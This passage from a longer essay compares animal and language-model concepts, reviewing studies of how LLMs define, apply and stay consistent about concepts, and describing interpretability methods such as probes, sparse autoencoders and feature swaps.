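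In 1956 Sellars wrote that all awareness of sorts, resemblances and facts is "a linguistic affair", but by 1981 he allowed that animals without language have their own systems of representation. Nelson uses this later view to argue that crows and amazons, a type of parrot, have conceptual abilities because they can match relations. After seeing two identical shapes, a bird has to choose another identical pair over a pair that differs, and neither pair contains any of the original shapes. Nelson thinks a mental map of particular things can't explain the birds' success, so they must be aware of sameness itself. Even if they go by uniformity, as the pigeons that judged same and different may have done, they are comparing relations without having words for them.

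In *Animals, thoughts and concepts* (2000), Hans-Johann Glock defends a position between "lingualism", the view that animals without language have no thoughts, and "mentalism", the view that their thoughts differ from ours only in degree. He holds that animals can have simple thoughts, but that our words for these thoughts bring in connections that go beyond anything the animals do. On his view, "the horse thinks a bear is near" may be the best available description of a simple thought, but it would be a mistake to attribute to the horse everything we mean by "bear".

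Newen later worked with Tobias Starzak on what it takes for an animal to have beliefs. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020) sets out their four criteria:

1. The animal has information about the world.
2. It can use the same information for different purposes, depending on what it wants.
3. The information has parts that the animal can process separately.
4. The animal can recombine the parts in new ways, and this leads to flexible behaviour.

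They think scrub jays meet all four. A jay that has hidden worms and peanuts remembers what it hid, where and when. If it gets hungry within a few hours, it looks for the worms, which it prefers, but once enough time has passed for the worms to spoil, it goes to the peanuts. If a rival was watching when it hid food, it will also hide the food again later.

Starzak and Newen also cite rats in an eight-armed maze. The rats learned that if they found ordinary food in the third arm in the morning, there would be chocolate in the seventh arm at noon. This shows that rats can connect a food with a place and a time, but they could have learned this pattern as a single rule. A rat that applied what it knew to a new combination of food, place and time would be better evidence of recombination.

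The horse could be tested this way without words. Suppose it has learned from repeated encounters that bears come to the river at dawn and leave by noon. One evening it finds fresh bear scent on a ridge where it has never smelled bear. If it then grazes on the ridge at noon but avoids it at dawn, it has combined a new place with what it knew about bears. If it avoids the ridge at dawn only after meeting a bear there, it may have learned only where and when it was frightened.

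## Testing how language models use general words

The parrot Alex answered questions in a word or two, mostly about objects in front of him. A language model can define "bear" and say what follows from something being a bear, so researchers can question it much as a teacher questions a pupil. But a correct answer may be poor evidence that a model has a concept, even if the same answer would be good evidence that a pupil does.

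### Why a correct definition counts for less

A pupil who says that a haiku is a poem of three lines, with five, seven and five syllables, probably understands what a haiku is. A language model has processed that definition in many wordings during training, so it may be able to give it without having the concept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of pupils who understand haikus can define them, and that 10% of those who don't can recite the definition. A correct definition is then 9.5 times as likely from a pupil who understands as from one who doesn't. If a model would define haikus correctly 99% of the time with the concept and 90% of the time without it, a correct definition is only 1.1 times as likely from a model that has the concept.

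Language models do more than look up answers. They memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity for this is limited, and they also write text that appears nowhere in their training data. Millière and Buckner contrast them with Blockhead, a machine Ned Block imagined in 1981, which converses by searching a giant database of all possible exchanges. Still, a model could have memorised the definition of a haiku, which is short and often repeated.

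Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a short exam works for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who believes that haikus have lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get them all wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question can reveal the mistake.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" states the argument formally. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each string in X the value 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, f\*, is correct, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of strings S such that any f in F_h that agrees with f\* on all of S must be f\*. A model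 has "potemkin understanding" if its interpretation agrees with f\* on all of S but differs from f\* on other strings. The name comes from Potemkin villages, facades with nothing behind them.

The number of correct answers needed to test for a concept depends heavily on F_h. For example, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to sort 20 poems into haikus and other poems. Suppose people only ever sort them in four ways, the right way and three common wrong ones. Three poems can then be enough to tell whether a pupil has the right idea. But if a model might sort them in any way at all, three correct answers still leave 2¹⁷ = 131,072 possible ways, only one of which is right.

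Nobody thinks models sort poems at random, so their possible mistakes must be far fewer than this. The argument shows that an exam written for people may not be valid for models, but whether a particular exam is valid depends on what mistakes models actually make.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that people also memorise definitions and standard problems, and pass exams without understanding much. This seems right, so a definition alone is not a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a keystone may have to include some applications of the concept. But the objection only weakens definitions as evidence that pupils understand, without making them better evidence that models do. Teachers have long dealt with the problem by asking pupils to use what they have defined, and we can test models the same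 way.

### Defining a concept and applying it

Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven models to define each one, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then asked the models to say whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit something so that it became an example or stopped being one. An editing task might be to complete a haiku with a section missing.

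In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked, it seemed to recognise that the word didn't rhyme. They claim that no person would give this combination of answers.

The table shows how often each model was wrong about a concept that it had defined correctly:

| Model | Classifying examples | Producing examples | Editing examples |
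|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The published failure rates for classification are double the actual rates, because Mancoridis and colleagues scaled them so that 1 means no better than guessing. According to the LessWrong post, this makes the failures look worse than they are, so the post halves the figures for all three tasks. But Mancoridis and colleagues describe doubling only the rates for tasks with a 50% chance of guessing right, and they name classification as the one they scaled. On that reading, the models failed about 40% of the time when they had to produce or edit an example.

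It is harder to say how well people would have done. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but they report no human scores. Some of the tasks also look difficult to mark. For psychological biases, they took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and hired behavioural scientists to label them. Two people who both understand the sunk cost fallacy could easily disagree about whether an angry post about a boyfriend shows it.

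The researchers also tried a stricter keystone, which required a model to define a concept and classify several examples correctly. They counted the model as understanding the concept if it then answered ten more questions correctly. The stricter keystone helped only a little, but ten correct answers in a row is a severe standard. A pupil who is right 95% of the time would pass about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and a model that is right 72% of the time would pass about 4% of the time. A model could therefore fail this test for nearly every concept and still apply most of them far better than chance.

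I think the results show that these models could define concepts much better than they could apply them. They don't rule out a similar gap in people, and giving a few dozen students the same tasks would be enough to measure it.

### Does a model agree with itself?

A model that misapplies a concept may have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, like a person who always gives haikus a middle line of eight syllables. Such a model has some concept, though the wrong one. Another model may apply one standard when it writes haikus and a different one when it judges them. There is less reason to think that this model has any single concept of a haiku.

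To tell these cases apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether what they had produced was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31%, where guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which are reasoning models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, contradicted themselves only about 2% of the time. But reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.0 Flash didn't write out these steps by default and contradicted itself only about 5% of the time.

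Surprisingly, DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted itself even though it got half of the editing tasks wrong. The LessWrong post raises the question of how a model can be so consistent and still apply concepts so badly. This may be because a model that chooses its own examples can choose easy ones. For the sunk cost fallacy, it might describe someone who sits through a dull film because the ticket was expensive, a textbook case that is easy to recognise afterwards. The test then resembles showing a pigeon only the pictures from its training.

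In a second test, the researchers took questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. When a model answered one correctly, they had it write five related questions, answer them and grade the answers. They also had it write and grade slightly wrong answers, to check that it didn't just approve everything. Across nine models, about 31% of the grades were not what they should have been. In one case, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they would be third cousins, but then marked that answer wrong.

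Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve a wrong answer. It is a lower bound on errors, but some of those errors may be slips in counting rather than misunderstandings of the concept. Working out third cousins takes several steps, and people who know exactly what a third cousin is sometimes lose count of the generations.

Two researchers repeated this kind of test on newer models. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek Chat and Mistral Large on 491 concepts. In each trial, a model had to produce something with a certain property and then judge whether it had that property. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right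 answer, and then had to answer the question it had written. These are some of the scores, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

| What the model had to do | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "none of the above" after making it the right answer | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Accept its own valid example of a concept | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Reject its own invalid example | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
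| Accept its own list of true examples | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

The margins of error are wide, especially in the first row, so the differences between the three models there may be due to chance. The contrast between the first two rows is too large to be due to chance. All three models usually recognised their own examples, but they did much worse when they had to choose "none of the above". However, the "none of the above" task is partly a test of editing. If a model's changes leave one of the old answers correct, the model is right to choose that answer, but the test still records a contradiction.

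GPT-4o had the worst score for contradicting itself about examples in the 2025 paper, but its answers agreed almost perfectly on several of the 2026 paper's tests with examples and properties. The two papers used different concepts and instructions, so a consistency score can't be a general measure of how stable a model's concepts are.

Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that the more consistent models more often repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, such as omitting a warning about when to seek urgent care. This held even after the researchers allowed for the models' scores on a medical exam. Within a single model, however, consistency about a concept didn't predict mistakes about it. The finding is suggestive at best, because the study compared only ten models and included no experiment to test whether consistency causes mistakes. One possible reason for the pattern is that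 a model that tends to approve whatever it reads will also approve its own work. The researchers say that they couldn't fully separate this tendency from consistency.

### The same categories in different tasks

People's concepts seem to stay much the same however a psychologist asks about them. Someone who lists similar features for a cobra and a boa will also rate them as similar, and will match them with each other rather than with a hammer. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested whether this is also true of language models, using 30 words, half for tools and half for reptiles and amphibians.

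They collected three kinds of data from people. Belgian students had listed features of each thing in Dutch. Americans had to decide which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, and other Americans rated the similarity of every pair from 1 to 7. From each set of answers, the researchers made a map in which similar things lie close together. They then calculated how much of the variation in distances on one map another map could account for. GPT-3, a model from 2020, did the same three tasks:

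| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Listing features and matching words | 96% | 72% |
| Listing features and rating pairs | 84% | Under 50% |
| Matching words and rating pairs | 72% | Under 50% |

The human figures are impressive because different people did the tasks, sometimes in a different language. Suresh and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 may have no stable core of concepts behind its answers. They noted that models of this kind compute each word's representation from the words around it, so new instructions may rearrange all the representations.

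However, most of the inconsistency came from one task, numerical rating. GPT-3's feature lists and word matches agreed with each other as well as the least consistent pair of human tasks did, and its feature lists accounted for 89% of the variation in the human feature lists. Its numerical ratings agreed poorly with all the other results, including people's ratings. A model that was poor at using a seven-point scale would produce this pattern even if it had a good concept of a cobra. Suresh and colleagues also found that letting some models reason step by step brought their results closer to people's, though the models remained less consistent than people.

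More recent evidence on emotions suggests the opposite. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compared how people and models distinguish concepts such as anger and fear when asked directly and indirectly. The models were more consistent between the two formats than people were. Models also agreed with one another about an emotion more than different groups of people did.

If models were less consistent than people about lizards and are more consistent about anger, the two differences can't both show a lack of concepts. The study of emotions correctly treats the models' greater consistency as a difference from people. But a textbook on emotion is also more consistent than most people's ideas, and nobody would say that its author lacks the concept of anger. How stable a model's answers are is a separate question from how closely they resemble people's.

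### Resemblance to human concepts

The best evidence that models organise words as people do comes from the reverse-dictionary task, in which a model reads a description and supplies the word. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* reports that Llama 3 70B supplied the right word 79.5% of the time after seeing one worked example and 89.5% after 24. Another 66 models showed similar trends, and larger ones generally did better.

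The researchers tested whether Llama was only matching descriptions with words. They gave it a misleading example that paired a description with a random word or string of letters, then asked for the word that fit the same description. When this was the only example, the model copied the wrong label. As the researchers added correct examples for other things, it increasingly gave the correct word. It also did worse when they scrambled the order of the words in the description, so it wasn't relying only on individual words.

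This rules out copying from the prompt, but the model may still have retrieved definitions from its training text. The model did about equally well with different descriptions of the same thing, which is better evidence against memorising. A harder test would describe a bear in terms that no dictionary uses, such as "the thing that makes campers hang their food in a tree", and describe a koala in terms usually used for bears. Pictures of smooth bark and rough gravel would test pigeons in a similar way.

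*LECAT* (2026) proposes a more systematic version, which would test separately whether a model has memorised which features go with a category, whether it extends them to unfamiliar instances, and whether it adjusts them to the context. For example, a model that knows bears are brown and eat salmon would also have to expect different features in a bear on sea ice.

In 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared the ratings that models and people gave to about 4,500 words. The models' ratings matched people's less well for sensory and motor features, which concern how people perceive things and act on them, than for other features. This is what we would expect if Piantadosi and Hill are right that a model can learn part of a concept's role from text but may miss what the thing looks or feels like. But it is weak evidence that models lack the concepts altogether, because people who have been blind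 from birth would presumably also give unusual ratings for how visible things are, and they have concepts of bears, rainbows and mirrors.

Other studies find differences between people and models that are hard to count as mistakes. In *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), people and models judged which of two words was more similar to a third. For "cat", people preferred "meow" and the models "rat". For "dryer", people chose "lint" and the models "dishwasher". People may sometimes judge similarity by what goes together, and models by what kind of thing something is, though the researchers warn that they are generalising from a few examples. If anything, the models' answer for "cat" is the better one by biological classification. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) asked three leading models to list properties of 293 abstract nouns, and argues that the models anchor the meanings of such words differently from people.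 Even if that is true, the models need not have got any of the meanings wrong.

### Drawing conclusions from a word

In *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency*, Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model that says mountains are tall knows what a mountain is. Their answer was close to Davidson's. A model that knows what a mountain is should also know related facts, such as that trees grow on mountains. So its answers to background questions should help predict whether it correctly answers the main question, such as whether mountains are tall.

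The researchers tested ten models from three families, OPT, T0 and the open GPT models from EleutherAI, the largest with 66 billion parameters. For each question in a test of common sense, they took related facts from a database and turned them into yes-or-no questions. At first the right answer to all of these background questions was "yes", so some smaller models outscored larger ones by saying "yes" to almost everything. The researchers had to add an equal number of questions whose answer was "no", much as Pepperberg needed a tray with no set of five on it to see whether Alex would say "none".

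The background answers predicted the main answers only weakly, but the scores rose with model size. Part of the rise may come from the researchers' measure, average precision. A model that answers 70% of the main questions correctly will score about 0.7 even if its background knowledge is unrelated to its answers, so a more accurate model tends to score higher anyway. These models are also very weak by present standards, so the question Sahu and colleagues asked is now more useful than their figures.

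In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fail to learn that B is A. They called this failure the reversal curse. If a model's training text says only that the oldest bear in a certain zoo is Bruno, the model may name Bruno when asked about the oldest bear but be unable to say who Bruno is. This looks damaging to an inferentialist, since anyone who understands "is" in such a sentence should see at once that it works in both directions.

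But the reversal curse concerns what a model retains from training. The model might still draw the conclusion if the first sentence were in its prompt. People who have learned the German for a list of English words also find it harder to translate from German to English, even though they understand that translation is symmetrical. The example is also about identity, which makes it more relevant to names than to general words. "Bears are animals" doesn't imply that animals are bears, and a model that reversed every sentence it learned would draw many false conclusions.

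*KLEAR* (2026) comes closer to testing inference itself, because its researchers put the facts the model needed into the prompt. They asked eight models questions in Korean that required the same knowledge but increasing skill in applying it. No model did better at the most demanding level than at the level below. Supplying the knowledge brought accuracy at the middle level to between 83% and 100% for every model except Aya Expanse 32B, but accuracy at the most demanding level stayed between 63% and 94%. When the researchers also told the models how the knowledge applied, all eight improved, by 3 to 15 percentage points.

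So some of the mistakes were not due to ignorance of the facts. A model could still make them and have the concepts, just as a law student who knows what negligence is may misjudge a complicated case. Also, a model that gets 94% of the hardest questions right once it has the facts is drawing most of the inferences they require.

### Finding mistakes without being told

The poem that didn't rhyme is the closest parallel in these experiments to the horse that looks back from the fence. GPT-4o produced a bad rhyme and then apparently recognised that it was bad, but only after the researchers asked. A question such as "Does this rhyme?" suggests that something may be wrong, and a model that has learned how conversations usually go might respond to that hint.

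All the tests of whether models are consistent with themselves share this limitation, because an experimenter always tells the model to check. Developers have built many systems in which a model reviews and revises its own work, and Mancoridis and Hitzig describe the evidence on when this succeeds as mixed. Even success would show only that a model can find a mistake when told to look for one, which is less than Allen's second condition requires.

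An experiment could test whether a model checks its rhymes without being asked. Suppose it writes 200 short poems with an ABAB scheme and may revise any of them before submitting them, and 80 of the first drafts contain a bad rhyme. If the model revises 60 of those 80 and only 12 of the 120 good ones, it has detected most of its mistakes itself. If it revises 30% of each group, it is rewriting poems regardless of whether their rhymes are bad. To test Allen's third condition, the experimenter would then check whether the first drafts of later poems had fewer bad rhymes. The model would have to learn this within the conversation, since using a model doesn't normally change its weights.

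Models have trouble correcting themselves even when someone tells them they are wrong. Gevers and Daelemans (2025), in *Do You Get the Hint?*, tested models on a board game called Concept. One player picks a word or phrase and conveys it by pointing to clues from a fixed set of 118. For the Eiffel Tower, the clues might be a building, metal and a flag that is blue, white and red. The other player guesses and learns only whether each guess is right. The models played the guesser, with clues from real games between people.

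People found the answer in 92% of rounds, but no model did so in more than 40%. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Small 24B, GPT-4.1 mini and the reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B. According to Gevers and Daelemans, the models had trouble working out why a player had chosen a clue and giving up their first idea when new clues arrived.

The comparison is less one-sided than these figures suggest. In one version of the test, the models got at most ten guesses, and people had found the answer within ten guesses in only 63% of rounds. In the other version, the models got as many guesses as the people had made and received new clues as the game went on. But the clue-giver had chosen those clues to correct a person's wrong guesses, and the model's guesses may have been wrong in different ways. Even so, a gap of more than 20 percentage points remains,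 and these games closely resemble ordinary conversation, in which people constantly revise what they take each other to mean.

### What a failure shows

A model that fails one of these tests may lack the concept, or the test may have kept it from using a concept it has. Researchers can try to find out which by changing the test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) asked models to recognise what a character in a story knew or believed, then to predict or judge the character's behaviour. A Llama model recognised the mental state 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the questions about behaviour correctly. Adding help to the prompt or training the models further closed part of the gap.

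These two remedies support different conclusions. If a few extra words in the prompt are enough, the model presumably already had the ability and wasn't using it, whereas further training may have given it a new ability. But a prompt can also do part of the task for the model. A reminder to think about what the character knows tells the model that this is relevant, which it was supposed to recognise without help. If the model needs that reminder every time, there is reason to doubt that it fully understands.

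The form of a question can also hide what a model has learned. Millière and Buckner explain that researchers often test grammar by giving a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and checking whether it assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is", rather than asking it whether a sentence is correct. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that models' direct accuracy on linguistic tests was mostly higher than their "meta" accuracy. The paper calls this difference an "inarticulate gap" and takes it as a sign of hidden competence. In the languages with the most training text, the gap shrank from about 23 percentage points in small models to about 4 in large ones. In languages with little text there was hardly any gap, but only because the direct scores were also close to chance.

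This result is almost the reverse of the one about haikus and rhymes, where models could state a rule but failed to follow it. Here they follow rules that they can't reliably report. Most native English speakers likewise use "a" and "the" correctly, though few could explain how. If we don't require speakers to state the rules they follow, it is unfair to require it of models. Failing to follow a rule one can state is more serious, at least for theories that take concepts to be abilities, since someone who can only recite what a haiku is has very little of the relevant ability.

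*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk posted that January without peer review, argues that language models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system, including the animals, children and people with brain injuries for whom psychologists have devised many tests. The speaker suggests that this mismatch may show that the word "concept" implies traits earlier research overlooked because every natural thinker had them.

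In people, the abilities to define a haiku, recognise one, write one and notice a bad one mostly go together, so teachers rarely need to say which of them understanding consists in. If models can have some of these abilities without the others, we need to say which ones understanding requires. Only direct comparisons with people could show that this pattern is unique to models, and the two papers that separated these abilities most clearly, on applying definitions and on self-agreement, report no human scores. The studies that do compare models with people are not all unfavourable to models. Brain injuries can also separate abilities that normally go together, which is one reason psychologists study such injuries.

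It is also unclear how much of the pattern will last. The definition and application tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, and the tests of self-agreement used models no newer than late 2025. No one seems to have published a repeat of either set of tests on models released in 2026. The failures could be temporary, as GPT-2's reply to the woman chased by a bear was. But a better score on the same 32 concepts would be hard to interpret, because the questions and labels are public and later models may have trained on them. A useful repeat would need new examples and a group of people doing the same tasks.

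## Looking inside language models

Even a perfect score on new questions would not show how a model arrived at its answers. Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that the process matters. He imagined a machine, Blockhead, that could hold a sensible conversation for an hour and still have "the intelligence of a toaster".

### Block's machine

Block's programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation between two people in which one side's remarks all make sense. To keep those remarks consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on. If the judge asked for help with a bear, the machine could give sound advice,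 but only because a programmer had thought of it and written it down.

Block concluded that being able to reply sensibly to anything is not enough for intelligence, by which he meant thought or reason. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own ability. Block's argument excludes only certain ways of producing answers, and he allowed that Martians with mental machinery quite different from ours could be intelligent.

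*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's argument and holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour counts, not the processes behind it. Anyone who holds this view has to explain what is wrong with the behaviour, since Block's machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge might have typed.

No one could build the full list. Block considered a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful English sentences of 20 words, and 100 sentences in an hour's conversation. That gives

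(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is a fair reply, but it limits what his machine can teach us about real systems. A language model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If it replies sensibly to almost anything, it must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

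Block also suggested a more practical machine that is a better comparison for language models. A machine that only had to do as well as most people might need "a relatively small number of trees plus a bag of tricks", where the trees are branching sets of stored replies. He took the tricks from Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist. If a user mentioned their father, the program might reply, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Memorised passages and shallow rules could explain much of what a model writes about bears. New test questions make this explanation less likely, and researchers can also test it by examining what happens inside the model.

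### Probes, features and interventions

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that every layer uses and adds to. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token it belongs to. After the last layer, the model can calculate the probabilities of the next token directly from it. To find out whether the model represents bears, researchers look at the vectors between the first and last layers.

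One method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off these vectors. A researcher might run 1,000 passages about bears and 1,000 about other things through the model and record a vector h for each from one layer. The researcher then adjusts a list of weights w and a constant b so that

p(bear) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out high for the passages about bears and low for the others. If the probe also sorts passages it wasn't trained on, h contains information about whether a passage is about bears. But the probe may have found only the word "bear", and the model may do nothing with the information. You can tell roughly how fast a car is going from the noise of its engine, but muffling the engine won't slow the car.

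Another method doesn't require the researcher to choose a category in advance. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns a large set of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, from which it can approximately rebuild each vector:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

For any one vector, nearly all the amounts a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on are zero. Researchers call these directions features. They look at the passages in which a feature is most active and name it after what the passages have in common. If one of the features concerns bears, that is better evidence that the model itself groups bears together than a successful probe is, because nobody told the algorithm to look for bears. But finding the feature doesn't show that it affects what the model writes.

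To find that out, researchers have to change the vector while the model is running. They can add a direction, remove one, or swap one for another. Suppose the vector extends 5 units in the direction for "spider" and 1 unit in the direction for "ant", and the two directions are at right angles. A swap changes these amounts to 1 and 5 and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. If the model then answers as though the animal were an ant, its answer depended on what the researchers changed.

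An experiment on Claude models shows why reading a state off a model isn't enough to show that the model uses it in a given task. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave a model passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language. They could read the word "Spanish" off the model's internal vectors about equally often in every task. They then swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". This changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, and from "Hola" to "Bonjour" when they asked for the word for "hello". But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected an inserted French sentence.

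The pattern was much the same across eight passages. The model must have had some other way of keeping to Spanish. A probe would not have shown that the state it detected affected some tasks but not others.

Interventions can mislead too. A large enough change may affect the model by a route it never normally uses, just as an electrode can move someone's arm without showing how they usually decide to move it. Researchers therefore need to keep their changes to a realistic size and compare the effects with those of similar changes in other directions.

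### One state, many cues

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic described a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active when the bridge came up in English, Japanese, Russian and several other languages. It was also active for photographs of the bridge, even though the researchers had trained the autoencoder they used to find it only on text. When they held the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model produced text identifying itself as the bridge.

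In 2025, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found features for smallness and for opposites that were active in all three languages, and others that indicated which language to answer in. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" made the model answer "cold" in the appropriate language.

Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in a newer model. They asked it in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in its middle layers. When they swapped these for "long" and "longer", the Chinese answer changed from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long").

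These results come close to showing one thing Allen and Hauser wanted to find in animals, a representation that doesn't depend on any one perceptible cue. A photograph of the bridge looks nothing like its name in Japanese, just as a male Diana monkey's eagle alarm sounds nothing like an eagle. They also weaken the suspicion that a model's state for "bear" can only be about the string "bear", since the state doesn't depend on that string alone if German text and pictures also activate it.

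However, the model may have learned to connect these cues because they often occur together. Training text contains many translations, and models that take images usually learn from pictures with captions. The pigeons that treated vertical lines like a red light had also connected two cues that didn't resemble each other, and expecting the same thing after both cues was enough to explain this. It would be stronger evidence of a concept if a model reached the same state by working out what a description was about, and then used that state to answer several different questions.

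### Swapping a concept the model has not mentioned

Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal states that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the vector h would affect the final vectors at the same position and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h.

J is a table of numbers that shows how changes in one layer usually affect the model's final vectors. Combined with the model's rule for turning those vectors into words, J gives each token in the vocabulary a direction in that layer. Moving h in the direction for "spider" generally makes the model more likely to use the word "spider", now or later. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens because J is an average of Jacobian matrices. Averaging picks out a general readiness to use a word rather than an effect peculiar to one prompt.

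In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 prompts that required a similar unstated step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The correct answer for the replacement became the model's top answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

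Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model identified the animal before it worked out the number of legs. This counts against a simpler explanation, that the direction for "spider" already contained some "8" and the direction for "ant" some "6", so that the animal swap changed the answer directly. In that case, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

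The researchers also tested whether one state could serve several purposes. They wrote prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and made the same swap from France to China in each. The model gave the Chinese capital, the Chinese language and Asia. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or about 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 trials. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for number words, and it failed most often where the lens had hardly detected the original word.

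A random disturbance would rarely produce the right capital of the right country, so 40% is far above chance. The model's internal state for France seems to be available for several inferences, whereas the horse's alarm may only make it run. Inferentialists look for this kind of connection, though most of the questions required only a single well-known fact.

A further experiment compared the lens with something more like a probe. For each concept, the researchers averaged the model's vectors over prompts that implied it through different cues without stating it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split each resulting direction into a part built from the lens's word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers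 held the relevant word directions fixed, swapping the remainder worked in only 6% of trials. So most of what this probe picked up had little direct effect on the model's reasoning.

Some of a model's abilities don't seem to need these word directions. A model can break lines at about the right length without any numbers appearing in the lens. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear, and changing those in the forties to numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same change didn't affect where the model broke its lines.

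The researchers then removed the ten strongest word directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to use. When they did this over a wide enough range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero. Scores on multiple-choice exams and on judging whether a text was positive or negative hardly changed. A good score on such tests is therefore weak evidence that a model is using the states that carry its unstated reasoning. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, perhaps because it then had less to keep track of internally.

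Gurnee and colleagues compare these states to a "global workspace", which in one theory of the brain makes information available for speech and deliberate thought. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts this information with the processing that controls a person's breathing and posture without their noticing. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss whether the comparison extends to consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and having a concept may not require experience.

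Dehaene and Naccache questioned one of the researchers during the work, and Anthropic revised its report partly in response. That scrutiny was useful, but the main experiments are still a company's study of its own models. Outsiders can apply the lens to open models, whose weights anyone can download, and it would be useful to know whether the swaps work as well in those models.

### Where models' categories differ from people's

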